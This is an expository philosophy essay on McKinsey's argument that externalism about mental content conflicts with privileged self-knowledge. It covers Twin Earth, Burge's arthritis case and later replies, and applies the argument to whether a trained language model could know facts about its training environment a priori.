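# McKinsey's argument against externalism and privileged access, applied to AI systems

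## Externalism, self-knowledge and how language models are trained

Externalism is the view that what a thought is about, and so its content, depends partly on the thinker's environment. Many philosophers who accept it also accept privileged access, the idea that a person can know what she is thinking without investigating her surroundings. In *Anti-Individualism and Privileged Access* (1991), the philosopher Michael McKinsey argued that the two views cannot both be true, since together they would let a thinker deduce facts about the outside world without investigating it. McKinsey wrote about people, but his reasoning applies to anything that has concepts. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are an interesting case because nearly everything that connects them to the world came through their training. Whether they think at all is disputed, so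 claims here about a model's thoughts, concepts or knowledge concern what follows if it has them.

Externalism claims more than that surroundings affect what people think. It holds that two people could be alike from the skin inward and still believe different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* illustrates the difference with mosquito bites. A mark on the skin is a mosquito bite only if a mosquito made it, so a mark made by a surgeon would not be a bite even if it had the same intrinsic properties. Radiation may cause cancer, but having cancer is a condition of the body, whatever caused it. Externalists think some beliefs are like the mosquito bite in this respect, while internalists think beliefs are like cancer.

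### Twin Earth

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in *The meaning of 'meaning'* (1975), an essay more about words than thoughts. The argument relies on the notion of a word's extension, the set of things the word is true of, so the extension of "rabbit" is the set of rabbits. Extension differs from intension, the term philosophers use for meaning in the fuller sense. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in intension even if every creature with one organ also has the other.

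Putnam imagines a planet almost exactly like Earth, where people even speak English. The liquid in its lakes and seas looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it is not H2O. It has a long chemical formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. Visitors from Earth would at first assume that "water" means the same on both planets, but would correct themselves after analysing the liquid.

In 1750, no chemist on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Oscar lived on Earth then and had a duplicate on Twin Earth. The two men had the same appearance, feelings and inner speech, and they would have put their beliefs about what they called "water" in the same words. Putnam argues that Oscar's word still applied to H2O and his duplicate's to XYZ, just as much in 1750 as in 1950. Nothing inside the two men accounts for this difference, so it must come from the liquid around them.

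Putnam argues that the word "water" did not cover XYZ in 1750, even though nobody then could have told the two liquids apart. Someone who points to a glass and says "this is water" means the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff she and other speakers have mostly been calling water. What counts as the same liquid is a scientific question that may take a long time to answer. An English speaker of 1750 who met a glass of XYZ would have called it water, and would have been wrong. The same goes for other natural kinds, whose members share an underlying nature, such as gold or elm trees. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same, but his word "elm" still applied only to elms.

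### From reference to thought

Oscar and his duplicate use "water" to refer to different things, and two further steps lead to the conclusion that their thoughts differ too. The first, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) lays it out, is a principle from Gottlob Frege and Rudolf Carnap that a term's meaning determines what it refers to. If that is right, words that refer to different things cannot have the same meaning, so "water" means one thing on Earth and another on Twin Earth. The second step extends this difference in meaning from sentences to the beliefs people use them to express. When Oscar says that water quenches thirst, he expresses a belief that is true only if H2O quenches thirst. His duplicate, using the same words, expresses a belief about XYZ.

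The second step needs more argument than it seems to. Tyler Burge, who accepts its conclusion, opens *Other Bodies* (1982) with a case in which a similar inference fails. Alfred correctly believes of a certain apple that it is wholesome. If the apple in front of him had instead been an identical-looking one that was rotten inside, his belief would have been false, but nothing about his mind need have been different. Burge thinks the sensible description is that Alfred applies the same content to different objects in the two situations. Someone could likewise say that Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth share a thought and are merely in front of different liquids.

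Burge's answer depends on how people report thoughts. Suppose a man called Adam hopes that there is some water within twenty miles. If "water" in that report is replaced with another description of the same liquid, such as "the stuff that flowed from the rock Moses struck", the report may become false, because Adam may not be thinking of the liquid that way. So the word "water" in the report both identifies a liquid and specifies how Adam thinks of it. But nobody could use that word to report truly what Adam's duplicate hopes for. An English speaker would have to coin another, and Burge suggests "twater". Reports of the two men's hopes therefore differ in the part that gives the content, whereas Alfred's belief, that the apple is wholesome, has the same description whichever apple is there.

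This reply would fail if "water" were indexical, like "here" or "this", whose reference changes with the speaker's situation while their meaning stays the same. Putnam had called natural-kind words indexical and had said that the two Oscars had the same thoughts. Burge rejects both claims. In English, "water" applies to H2O wherever the speaker is. Colin McGinn had already extended Putnam's point to beliefs in 1977, though on Burge's reading McGinn's argument showed no more than the apple case does.

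Another problem with the example is that human bodies are mostly water, so nobody on Earth could have an exact physical double on a planet without water. Burge notes that the example could use aluminium instead, which people do not ordinarily ingest.

Not everyone is persuaded. Some philosophers grant that the twins' thoughts differ in "wide" content but hold that they share "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the thinker. Others think XYZ might count as a kind of water. Externalism had been close to orthodoxy for decades, but in a 2009 PhilPapers survey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, only 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned toward it, while 20% favoured internalism and the rest gave some other answer.

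Externalism can also be illustrated without science fiction. British and American English swap the names "chicory" and "endive". A Briton and an American who cannot tell the two plants apart may be alike internally in every relevant way, yet refer to different plants when they say that chicory is delicious, because the people around them use the word differently.

### What other speakers contribute

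Burge had based an argument on that kind of difference in *Individualism and the mental* (1979). The first of its three steps describes a patient with many true beliefs about arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that stiff joints are a symptom. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and he gives up the belief.

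In the second step, Burge supposes that everything about the man's body and experience is the same up to the moment he speaks to the doctor. He has the same pains and has heard and spoken the same words. The only difference is that in his community, doctors use "arthritis", and dictionaries define it, to cover a broader range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. In the third step, Burge concludes that this second man has no beliefs about arthritis. The people around him do not use "arthritis" to mean arthritis, he knows no other word that means it, and it is hard to see how he could have picked up the notion. His worry is about some broader condition, and he is correct that he has it in his thigh.

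Unlike Twin Earth, which makes content depend on the physical environment, the arthritis case makes it depend on a linguistic community, and it works for concepts that have nothing to do with hidden chemistry. It is also easier to resist. Tim Crane objected that the patient is disposed to say and do the same things in both situations, and is better described as having the broader concept in both and merely using the wrong word for it in the first. Brian Loar's work suggests a more modest limit, that the argument may apply only to concepts for which a thinker defers to other speakers. Even then it would cover many concepts, since few people could say unaided what distinguishes arthritis from similar diseases.

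### Knowing one's own thoughts

People learn many things about themselves the same way others would, for example by measuring their height. Knowledge of one's own beliefs, hopes and aches seems different. Wright, Smith and Macdonald (2000), in *Knowing Our Own Minds*, describe three features of this knowledge. It is immediate, meaning that a person does not work it out from evidence. It is authoritative, meaning that others normally take the person's word for it, though they may have reason not to. It is also salient, meaning that if someone has toothache or hopes for rain, others expect them to be aware of it.

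One reason to accept this picture, beyond habit, is a regress that Wright and colleagues point out. If a person could learn what she believes only by inferring it from her other beliefs, she would first have to recognise that she held those, and so on without end. So some knowledge of one's own mind cannot depend on such inference.

Another ground comes from Gareth Evans, who observed that when you are asked whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world, not yourself. Alex Byrne develops the point in *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011), a symposium with Matthew Boyle. On Byrne's account, a person reasons from "there will be a war" to "I believe that there will be a war". By ordinary standards this is very poor reasoning, because the coming of a war is no evidence that any particular person expects it. But anyone who reasons from a premise believes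 it, so the conclusion is true even when the premise is false. The method usually requires no new inquiry, because the person has already made up her mind and only has to recall her view.

McKinsey grants that people can be mistaken about what they believe, intend or want. The claim of privileged access is only that they can in principle find out "just by thinking", without assuming anything about the physical world outside them.

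In *Introspection and Evidence*, Byrne distinguishes two easily confused advantages that people have in knowing their own minds. *Peculiar access* is a way of finding out about one's own mind that works only in one's own case. I feel my own itch, but to learn about yours I have to see you scratch, notice the insect bite, or hear about it from you. A person has *privileged access* if her beliefs about her own mental states are more likely to amount to knowledge than her beliefs about other people's. She can have this advantage and still often be wrong about her own mind. Similarly, a novice astronomer who mistakes the pole star for Venus is bad at knowing whether he is seeing a planet, but he is probably worse at knowing whether a colleague is seeing one, since her eyes may be shut.

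Neither advantage guarantees the other. A special method can be unreliable. Byrne imagines a clairvoyant who picks winning horses by the names that pop into his head, and most of his picks are wrong. Someone who learned about himself only by watching his own behaviour might still know himself better than his friends do, because he is always there to watch.

In the debate about McKinsey's argument, "privileged access" means the ability to know what one is thinking without empirical investigation of the world. Byrne uses the term for a separate matter, whether a thinker is more accurate about her own thoughts than others are. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, following Byrne, externalism primarily threatens "peculiar access", a way of knowing one's own thoughts that others can't use. Even if Oscar had to look outward to learn his own thoughts, he might still be better placed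 to learn them than anyone else.

McKinsey calls knowledge of this kind *a priori*. In this debate, a person knows something a priori if she knows it without perceptual observation or empirical investigation of the world. This includes what she knows by introspection, even if introspection involves some inner experience. Oscar therefore knows a priori that he is thinking that water is wet, but he needs evidence from the world to know that it is raining. Boghossian and Peacocke's *Introduction* to the subject gives a stricter definition, which excludes any justification from the character of experience and usually takes logic and arithmetic as its examples.

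This looks odd alongside externalism. If the content of a thought depends on what liquid fills the lakes or on how other people use a word, it depends on things that hardly anyone considers when saying what they think.

### How a language model is made

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. Training sets these values. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the network over a very large body of text, mostly from web pages, books and articles, which they have split into tokens (words or pieces of words). The usual task is to predict the next token, as the appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure changes the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came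 next more probable. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a model with 16 billion parameters trained on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Many developers do not publish such details, but *Olmo 3* (2025) presents a family of models released with their training data as well as their finished weights.

A pretrained model continues text. Fine-tuning changes its weights further so that it answers questions and follows instructions. Developers first train it on examples of good responses. They trained the agent in *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) on about 100,000 such examples, adjusting it only for its predictions of the response, so that it learned to answer instructions instead of reproducing them. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training shifts the weights toward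 answers that score well. In a common version, the scoring system is a second model trained on people's rankings of outputs. Some of the training material comes from AI systems. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that its model Claude helps write training data for later versions, drawing on a document that describes how the company wants it to behave.

Once a model is in use, its weights normally stay the same, but its prompt varies. The prompt is the text the model receives, such as instructions, a question, documents and the conversation so far. It can include a statement of how the developers trained the model, and a model that repeats this statement is like a person passing on what someone has just told her. The weights are connected to the world less directly. People drank from rivers and wrote about them, some of those sentences ended up in a data set, and the training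 procedure adjusted the weights to fit. A model's *training environment* comprises the data, feedback and processes that shaped its weights, together with the parts of the world that produced them. If a model has a concept of water, an externalist would look to its training environment for whatever makes it a concept of water and not of something else.

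## McKinsey's argument and its version for a trained model

Oscar is thinking that water is wet. If externalists are right, he can think this only if some fact about his environment holds. This claim is the dependence thesis. McKinsey calls the fact in question E and deliberately leaves open what it is, though the simplest candidate is that water exists. His argument, which he restated in *Forms of Externalism and Privileged Access* (2002), runs as follows:

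1. Oscar can know a priori what he is thinking, namely that water is wet.
2. The claim that he is thinking this logically implies E.
3. So Oscar can know E a priori.
4. But E is a claim about things outside Oscar, and he cannot know such a claim a priori.

Step 1 is privileged access and step 2 is the dependence thesis. Together they imply step 3, which contradicts step 4. McKinsey thinks step 4 is obvious whatever E turns out to be, so he concludes that steps 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

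The move to step 3 relies on a principle that McKinsey calls closure of apriority. If a person can know one claim a priori, and that claim logically implies another, she can know the second a priori too. For example, someone who can work out in her head that 91 is 7 times 13 can also work out that 91 is not prime. In the same way, Oscar could notice what he is thinking and deduce E without investigating his surroundings.

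This argument is easily confused with a worse one, according to which Oscar must know E before he can know what he is thinking. Burge had objected to that reasoning, and McKinsey agrees with him. Every claim has infinitely many logical consequences, and nobody has to go through them all before knowing the claim. McKinsey's argument originally used a closure principle that he later thought was too strong, and he replaced it in 1978.

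Under step 1, Oscar must know that he is thinking that water is wet, not just that something is going on in his mind. The philosopher Donald Davidson had defended self-knowledge by pointing out that a thought can be inside the head even if people describe it by relating it to things outside. McKinsey replies that awareness of an inner episode is not much of a privilege if, for all Oscar can tell, the episode might be indigestion.

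### The sense in which thoughts depend on the world

Burge holds that externalism and privileged access are compatible. McKinsey thinks Burge makes this look plausible only by relying on a weak sense of "depends". Saul Kripke argued that no one could have existed without the biological parents she actually had. If Kripke is right, Oscar could not have had any thoughts unless his mother had existed. This is a *metaphysical* necessity, a limit on what could have happened, and Oscar cannot discover it by reflecting on his thoughts. He can know a priori that he exists without being able to know a priori that his mother did. If his thoughts about water depend on water only in this way, he can know what he is thinking without being able to deduce anything about his surroundings.

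McKinsey accepts all this but thinks it makes externalism trivial. Oscar's belief that 2 + 2 = 4 would also depend on his environment, because he could not have had that belief without his mother. No internalist would deny this. So McKinsey takes externalists to mean something stronger, that E follows from what it *means* to say that someone is thinking that water is wet. A person could then deduce E using only conceptual truths and self-evident rules of inference. In a reply to the philosopher Anthony Brueckner, McKinsey (1994) argued that externalism is either trivial or inconsistent with privileged access.

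There may be a middle position. Brueckner answered, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that thoughts about water might metaphysically require something specific to their content, such as water. That requirement would not be trivial, unlike the requirement that Oscar's mother exist, which applies to all his thoughts whatever their content. McKinsey says he has looked for a definition that separates the two kinds of requirement without appealing to logical implication, and that every one he tried ran into new problems. This is a reason to doubt that such a definition exists, but it is not proof.

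### Boghossian's and Brown's versions

Boghossian (1997), in *What the Externalist Can Know a Priori*, gives a shorter argument that Oscar could go through himself:

1. I have the concept *water* only if water exists.
2. I do have that concept.
3. So water exists.

If Oscar has privileged access, he can know the second premise a priori. Boghossian argues that an externalist who relies on Twin Earth has to say that Oscar can know the first premise a priori too. Oscar knows no chemistry, so he did not acquire the concept by theorising about H2O. What goes on inside him can't be the whole explanation either, because his twin is the same inside and lacks the concept. Contact with water seems to have made the difference, and Boghossian thinks Oscar could work this out by reflection. Strictly, the conclusion should be that water existed at some time.

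In this version Oscar must be able to know both premises a priori. McKinsey only needs the implication in his step 2 to be logical, and he thinks finding out that it holds might take empirical knowledge. Philosophers often treat the arguments as interchangeable, but Jackman points out in *Incompatibility Arguments and Semantic Self Knowledge* that they are not identical. Jackman finds a serious flaw in Boghossian's version and in a similar one by Jessica Brown, but thinks the flaw is harder to attribute to McKinsey.

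An obvious objection to Boghossian's first premise is that Oscar could have learned the concept from other people. Brown had allowed for this in 1995 by making E a disjunction. Either the thinker's environment contains water and *water* is a natural-kind concept, or the thinker belongs to a community that has the concept. The first half comes from arguments like Putnam's and the second from arguments like Burge's. Noordhof adapts this formulation in *Outsmarting the McKinsey-Brown argument?* (2004). Boghossian says his conclusion could be changed similarly, to "either water exists or other speakers who have the concept do", and would be no easier to accept. Oscar should not be able to establish from his armchair that other people exist, either.

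The disjunction still leaves a gap, because a chemist who had never come across water, or met anyone with the concept of water, might acquire the concept by working out that hydrogen and oxygen could combine. Brown therefore restricts the argument to thinkers who are "agnostic" about the concept. Ball (2007) explains in *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* that these thinkers have no view about what something must be made of to count as water. The argument then works only if Oscar can know a priori both what he is thinking and that he is agnostic, and Noordhof doubts that Brown has shown that he can.

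Brueckner complained that McKinsey was vague about what E is. McKinsey replied that he wanted an argument against every interesting form of externalism, so it should not depend on any one account of what water thoughts require. But the choice of E does affect how absurd the conclusion seems. Hardly anyone thinks Oscar could prove a priori that water exists. The claim that *something* exists outside him is much weaker, and McKinsey concedes that some philosophers may not find it absurd that Oscar could know this a priori, though McKinsey himself does.

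### Ways out

These arguments show only that the claims conflict. Boghossian expressly declines to say whether to reject externalism or privileged access, and McKinsey took no position on this in 1991. There are five main ways to avoid the contradiction.

One response is to reject externalism, which requires another account of Twin Earth and the arthritis case. Ball's response is less drastic. He agrees that Oscar and his twin have different thoughts because their environments differ, but he denies that this supports the dependence thesis. Twin Earth shows that one man in one situation lacks the concept *water*, not that nobody could have the concept without contact with water. Ball argues that this stronger claim is false.

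McKinsey gives up privileged access to the content of many thoughts. In his clearest example, a new graduate student, Dave, sees a man in old clothes sweeping the seminar room and remarks that the janitor is hardworking. The man is actually Larry, the department chairman. So Dave thinks that Larry is a janitor, which logically implies that Larry exists. Since Dave cannot know a priori that Larry exists, he cannot know a priori that he is thinking this about Larry. McKinsey believes the same holds for thoughts about water, though he admits this is harder to establish for natural kinds than for names. He thinks people still have privileged access to whatever makes a thought the particular thought it is, and he infers that nothing about the outside world follows logically from those features.

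Others accept the dependence thesis but deny that anyone can know it a priori. Perhaps Oscar's thought requires water, but he could find this out only by learning something about the liquid around him. That would block Boghossian's argument, but it would block McKinsey's only if the requirement also turned out not to be a logical one.

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright object to the inference instead. They hold that Oscar can have warrant for both premises, meaning that he can reasonably believe them, and still gain no new warrant for the conclusion by deducing it. On their view, he can reasonably believe the premises only if he already takes the existence of water for granted, so he cannot use them to support it. McKinsey replies that his argument needs only closure of apriority, which he thinks can hold even when a deduction provides no new warrant.

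The last option is to accept that Oscar can know E a priori. Noordhof calls this "outsmarting" the argument, a term from the *Philosopher's Lexicon* for embracing a conclusion that an opponent meant to be absurd. He first rejects the premises, then argues that the conclusion would be less strange than it sounds.

### The argument in a language model's own case

Suppose that a language model has the concept *water*. Boghossian's argument, with a disjunctive conclusion like Brown's, then has a counterpart in which "I" is the model:

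1. I can know a priori that I have the concept *water*.
2. I can know a priori that if I have the concept *water*, then my training environment included water, or people who had that concept.
3. By deducing a conclusion from premises I know a priori, I can come to know it a priori.
4. So I can know a priori that my training environment included water, or people who had that concept.
5. But I cannot know anything a priori about what my training environment included.

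As with Oscar, the first three steps lead to the fourth, which contradicts the fifth. The training environment replaces Oscar's surroundings. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the history of the text a model learns from may be enough for its words to refer, but *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects that such a history does not fully explain what reference is. The past tense in step 4 suits a model that has finished training.

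A model can produce these five sentences even if it knows none of them, since it may have seen papers on the subject in training. It can also say that water exists, and that people wrote about it, without going through the argument. Oscar doesn't need the argument to know that water exists either, because he has seen it and drunk it. The argument still isn't redundant, because it concerns whether he and the model could also know that water exists just by recognising what concepts they have.

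A model might reason instead that it has weights, that something must have set them, and that it was therefore trained. That may be a good inference, but it resembles the one from Oscar's existence to his mother's. The model could draw the same conclusion from any thought, including one about arithmetic. An externalist's conclusion about water has to follow from the concept *water* in particular.

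Brown's restriction to agnostic thinkers causes more trouble for a trained model than for Oscar. A model trained on a large part of the web will normally say that water is H2O. If that counts as having a view about what water is made of, the model is not agnostic, and Brown's argument doesn't rule out that it acquired the concept through chemistry. A model could in principle learn about hydrogen and oxygen from texts that never mentioned water, and work out that the two could combine. To close this gap, step 2 would need a third alternative, that the training environment included enough chemistry to form the concept. The conclusion would be weaker, but still about the training environment. Another solution is to choose a concept of a natural kind whose underlying nature the model has no view about.

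Each of the five responses applies to a particular step. Someone who rejects or limits privileged access denies step 1. Perhaps a model can discover which concepts it has only by examining what it writes, as an outsider would. Or perhaps none of its self-knowledge is a priori, because all of it came from training on data about the world.

Two of the others concern step 2. An internalist denies that the concept requires anything of the training environment, and holds that a network with exactly the same weights would have the same concept even if the weights had come about by chance. Ball's position is less extreme, since he can allow that a model's history affects which concepts it has while denying that this particular concept requires contact with water. A philosopher who thinks the dependence thesis is true but empirical would say that the model needs evidence for it, such as evidence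 of how its developers trained it or what the people who wrote its training data were writing about. In McKinsey's version, step 2 would be only the claim that having the concept *logically implies* the fact about training, so this philosopher would have to deny that the implication is logical.

Davies and Wright object to step 3. If the model's belief that it has the concept *water* is reasonable only because the model already takes a suitable training environment for granted, the deduction gives it no new reason to believe step 4. One can instead accept the conclusion and reject step 5, granting that the model can know one very general fact about its training a priori. It still would not know a priori which documents were in its training data, or whether any of them were accurate.

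## What the world must contain for a language model to have a concept

According to step 2 of the model's argument, a model with the concept *water* must have had a training environment that included water or people with that concept. Externalists could choose other conditions. For a model trained mostly on text, four are worth comparing:

| Condition | Requirement | View behind it | What the model could conclude |
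|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | The system had contact with water through cameras or other instruments | A strict version of Putnam's 1981 view that words need links to perception and action | Water existed, and my sensors registered it |
| Writers | People who had contact with water wrote text that reached the model | Kripke's and Putnam's historical accounts of reference | Water existed, and people who had encountered it wrote about it |
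| Community | The model learned from people who had the concept | Burge's arthritis case | Other thinkers existed and had this concept |
| Corpus | The training data contained the word "water" | No standard externalist theory | Some text contained a certain string of letters |

The dependence thesis treats E as *necessary* for having the concept. Most of the debate about externalism and language models is instead about whether a connection through text is *sufficient* for a model's words to refer to things. Even if text alone can't give a model the concept *water*, a model might still need to have learned from text to have that concept.

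### Putnam's talking machine

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam considers a machine that does nothing but exchange words. Alan Turing had proposed testing whether a machine can think by seeing whether it can pass for a person in typed conversation. Putnam asks whether such a conversation could also establish that a machine refers to things as people do, and he answers that it could not. (The same chapter contains his argument that a brain in a vat could not truly think that it was one.)

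Putnam's machine can chat about apples but has no sense organs to recognise one with. What Putnam calls language entry rules can take a speaker from seeing an apple to saying "I see an apple", and language exit rules can take a speaker from saying "I am going to buy some apples" to going to the shop. The machine has neither kind of rule, so he regards its conversation as mere play with sentences. Two such machines could go on fooling each other even if the rest of the world disappeared.

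Putnam anticipated the reply that the machine is connected to apples through its designers, who have seen and eaten them. He thought this connection too weak, because the same machine could conceivably have existed in a world without apples and would keep talking in the same way if all apples vanished.

An externalist should not put much weight on the first of these reasons. Oscar's inner life could conceivably have been the same on a planet without water, but externalists don't conclude from this that he fails to refer to water. Insensitivity to change is a better reason. People would notice if apples vanished, whereas a model with fixed weights would not, unless a prompt included the news. Still, people often refer to things they cannot monitor. Cappelen and Dever (2025) point out in *Going Whole Hog* that we can talk about Plato, who is dead, and that they can write about the Tianzi mountains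 in China without having been there.

Putnam could not have thought that every word needs its own link to perception, since his word "elm" applied to elms even though he couldn't recognise one. His requirement makes more sense when applied to a speaker's language as a whole. A robot whose camera had only faced a dry warehouse could then pick up the word "water" from people, as long as it could perceive and act on other things. So Putnam's view supports a more general condition rather than the sensor condition for water in particular. From that general condition, a model could conclude only that it had at some point perceived or acted on something.

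Many models also learn from photographs, which differ from sentences because a photographer who mistakes water for gin does not change how the water looks in the picture. But H2O and XYZ would look the same in a photograph, so a photograph shows water rather than XYZ because of where it was taken. The photograph's history therefore connects the model to water, much as a sentence's history might.

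### Reference through the history of words

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a word's history may be enough for it to refer. They imagine a logic student, Luke, who sends a text message saying that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved this, and Luke's only source on Peano is an article consisting of that one false sentence. Yet Luke has said something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, they would have said nothing about anyone. The difference is that Luke belongs to a linguistic community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

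Suppose that a model trains on the sentence Luke read and produces the same claim. Its input was only a string of letters, but the people who wrote that string used a name that others had used before them, in a line going back to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history can connect the model's word to Peano even if the model cannot find out about the history. They do not claim to settle the question, because it depends on whether a model can belong to a linguistic community.

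The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued the opposite with a story about an octopus. The octopus taps an underwater cable between two English speakers and learns to predict their replies, but it has never seen the things they discuss and could not pick them out if it did. Cappelen and Dever reply that speakers can refer to things they cannot pick out, as "elm" again shows. On their externalist view, a model trained on humanity's written record comes into causal contact with the things the record is about.

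Mandelkern and Linzen end with the example of Izzy, who has spent his life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies, and he eventually uses it well enough to write "Get me out of here!" They expect most people to agree that Izzy's words refer to things outside the chamber. If so, a person can have the concept *water* without having seen or touched any outside his own body. The example is less decisive for language models, because Izzy wants to get out and his messages might make someone open the door, which gives him something like the link to action that Putnam's machine lacks.

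A model's history is also more mixed than Luke's. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many linguistic communities at once, which could make the reference of some of its words indeterminate. British and American writers use "chicory" for two different plants. Unless a model trained on both keeps the two uses apart, there may be no fact about which plant its word refers to, and the model could conclude at most that one or the other was in its training environment.

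Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the words a model produces refer, and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. A sentence could be about water even if whatever produced it had no thoughts, so their argument doesn't show that a model has the concept *water*. But if a model does have concepts, the history of its words may explain what makes one of those concepts a concept of water.

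### Whether borrowing a reference takes an intention

Kripke held that names pass between speakers through a causal chain, but that a person who learns a name must also intend to use it for the same thing as the person she heard it from. If someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, he is not referring to the emperor when he uses it.

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that language models cannot have such intentions. They accept that the intention may be implicit, as it is in a child who couldn't explain what reference is. It is enough, on their view, that someone who reads about Peano acquires a concept of him, and that this concept later leads her to use his name. Mandelkern and Linzen had suggested a similarly minimal intention and left open whether models could have it.

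Hattiangadi and Schoubye give several reasons for thinking models can't. One is that a model processes tokens, which need not match units of meaning, and represents each token with a vector (a list of numbers). "Bat" gets the same vector whether it means the animal or the sports equipment. For the same reason, they say, if a famous boxer is the main source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", the name will refer to the boxer even when the model is telling another Muhammad his credit score.

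This is true only of the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić (2026) explain in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* that a network then recalculates each token's vector based on the tokens around it. Training leads the network to move the vector for "racket" in one direction when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and in another when the word means a noise. A model can therefore distinguish two words with the same spelling.

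Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that developers train models to predict tokens, so if a model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next token. And since the same kind of network can learn from images, brain scans or protein data, they see nothing in its vectors that marks them as representing language. But the training objective doesn't determine how a network meets it, and nerve cells have no labels showing what they represent either. Lyre (2024), in *Understanding AI*, thinks the strongest reason to credit models with some understanding is that they develop internal models of the world. If they do, predicting tokens well may involve representing what the tokens are about.

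Stone and Stojnić reject the requirement itself. Someone who means to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat" by mistake. She used the word "bat" without intending to, and it still means *bat*. In another of their examples, a doctor means to remind his child about a test at 4pm but sends the message to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient at 4pm, the nurse can reasonably claim to have followed the doctor's instructions, because the message had a meaning the doctor did not intend.

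These examples do not fully answer Kripke, whose point was about what people intend when they *learn* a name, because the doctor presumably learned the word "test" in the normal way. But Stone and Stojnić also have an account of learning, on which a listener has to work out whether she is hearing a familiar word or a new one that sounds the same. They think this largely unconscious inference connects her word to other people's. On this view, the aardvark's owner has coined a new word that is spelled like an existing one. A model might make the connection too, if training led it to sort its input into the right words.

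Another proposal is that the necessary intentions belong to a model's developers. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* defends a version on which a model's names are not linked to chains of human communication, but its outputs can be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true answers. Stone and Stojnić are sceptical that meaning could come from designers, since designers do not decide the content of a chatbot's individual sentences. The proposal would also be of little use in McKinsey's argument. A model could conclude from its concept of water that it had designers with a certain purpose, but it could conclude the same from its concept of Plato. All its thoughts would depend on its designers, whatever they were about, just as all Oscar's thoughts depend on his mother.

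An intention to defer would be a fact about the model, not its environment. So if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, we have reason to doubt that a model has the concept *water*, but their argument doesn't change what having the concept would require of the model's training. The intention wouldn't guarantee that a community exists to defer to, since a person can intend to follow the usage of people who turn out not to exist.

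### Is the history necessary?

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, objects that a word's history cannot by itself determine what the word refers to. The history of "water" leads back to oxygen as well as to water, because oxygen was present wherever people encountered water. So the history does not explain why "water" refers to water and not to oxygen. Ostertag considers adding that ordinary speakers defer to chemists, who use the word only for pure samples. But chemists' usage varies. A chemist who needs a warm bath to keep a reaction at the right temperature will accept water that would be useless for a study sensitive to isotopes.

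But Ostertag accepts that history can explain why "water" on Earth refers to H2O instead of XYZ, since only H2O is part of the word's history. He says this kind of difference is necessary for the word to refer as it does, but is not a complete explanation. The dependence thesis needs only a necessary condition, so an externalist could accept Ostertag's objection and still use McKinsey's reasoning.

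Hattiangadi and Schoubye provide a version of Twin Earth for models, although they use it for another purpose. They imagine a community whose language, English*, has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If English* text had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would plausibly end up with the same weights as one trained on English. A less extreme case doesn't require people who mean such different things to write the same text, which may be hard to believe. Suppose one model trains on everything people on Earth had written about "water" by 1750, and another on the corresponding texts from Twin Earth. The texts are identical, and so are the weights. An externalist who accepts Putnam's verdict about Oscar should say that only the first model can have the concept *water*.

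Neither model has sensors, and their corpora are identical letter for letter. The relevant difference is in the liquids their writers encountered, and this favours the writer condition. But as Ball objected in Oscar's case, this doesn't show that every model with the concept must have acquired it from people who had encountered water.

Burge's arthritis case can be adapted in the same way to support the community condition. Two models could train on identical messages from patients who complain of "arthritis", but in two communities where doctors use the word for different ranges of ailments. If the patients defer to their doctors, the two models' words may differ in meaning even though neither corpus contains anything the doctors wrote. The condition would then concern people whose writing the model has never processed. It could also hold for a kind that people had made up.

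### Arguing from meaning to the world

In a 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever proposed that a system can refer to whatever is the dominant causal source of a body of information it received in training. They now think that defenders of language models should not start from such theories. A sceptic typically argues that a model can talk about the world only if it meets some condition, that it fails to meet it, and that it therefore cannot talk about the world. Cappelen and Dever turn this around:

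1. ChatGPT can talk about the world.
2. If it can, it meets whatever conditions this requires.
3. So it meets those conditions.

They are more certain that ChatGPT is talking about Paris when it says that Paris is the capital of France than of any theory of how words refer.

McKinsey, like Cappelen and Dever, argues from a thought or a sentence to what it requires of the world. But Cappelen and Dever learn their first premise by using ChatGPT, so it is not paradoxical that they can draw a conclusion about its connections to the world. The difficulty arises only if the model can know the corresponding premise about itself a priori. Their conclusion is also not very informative, because it does not specify which conditions must be met.

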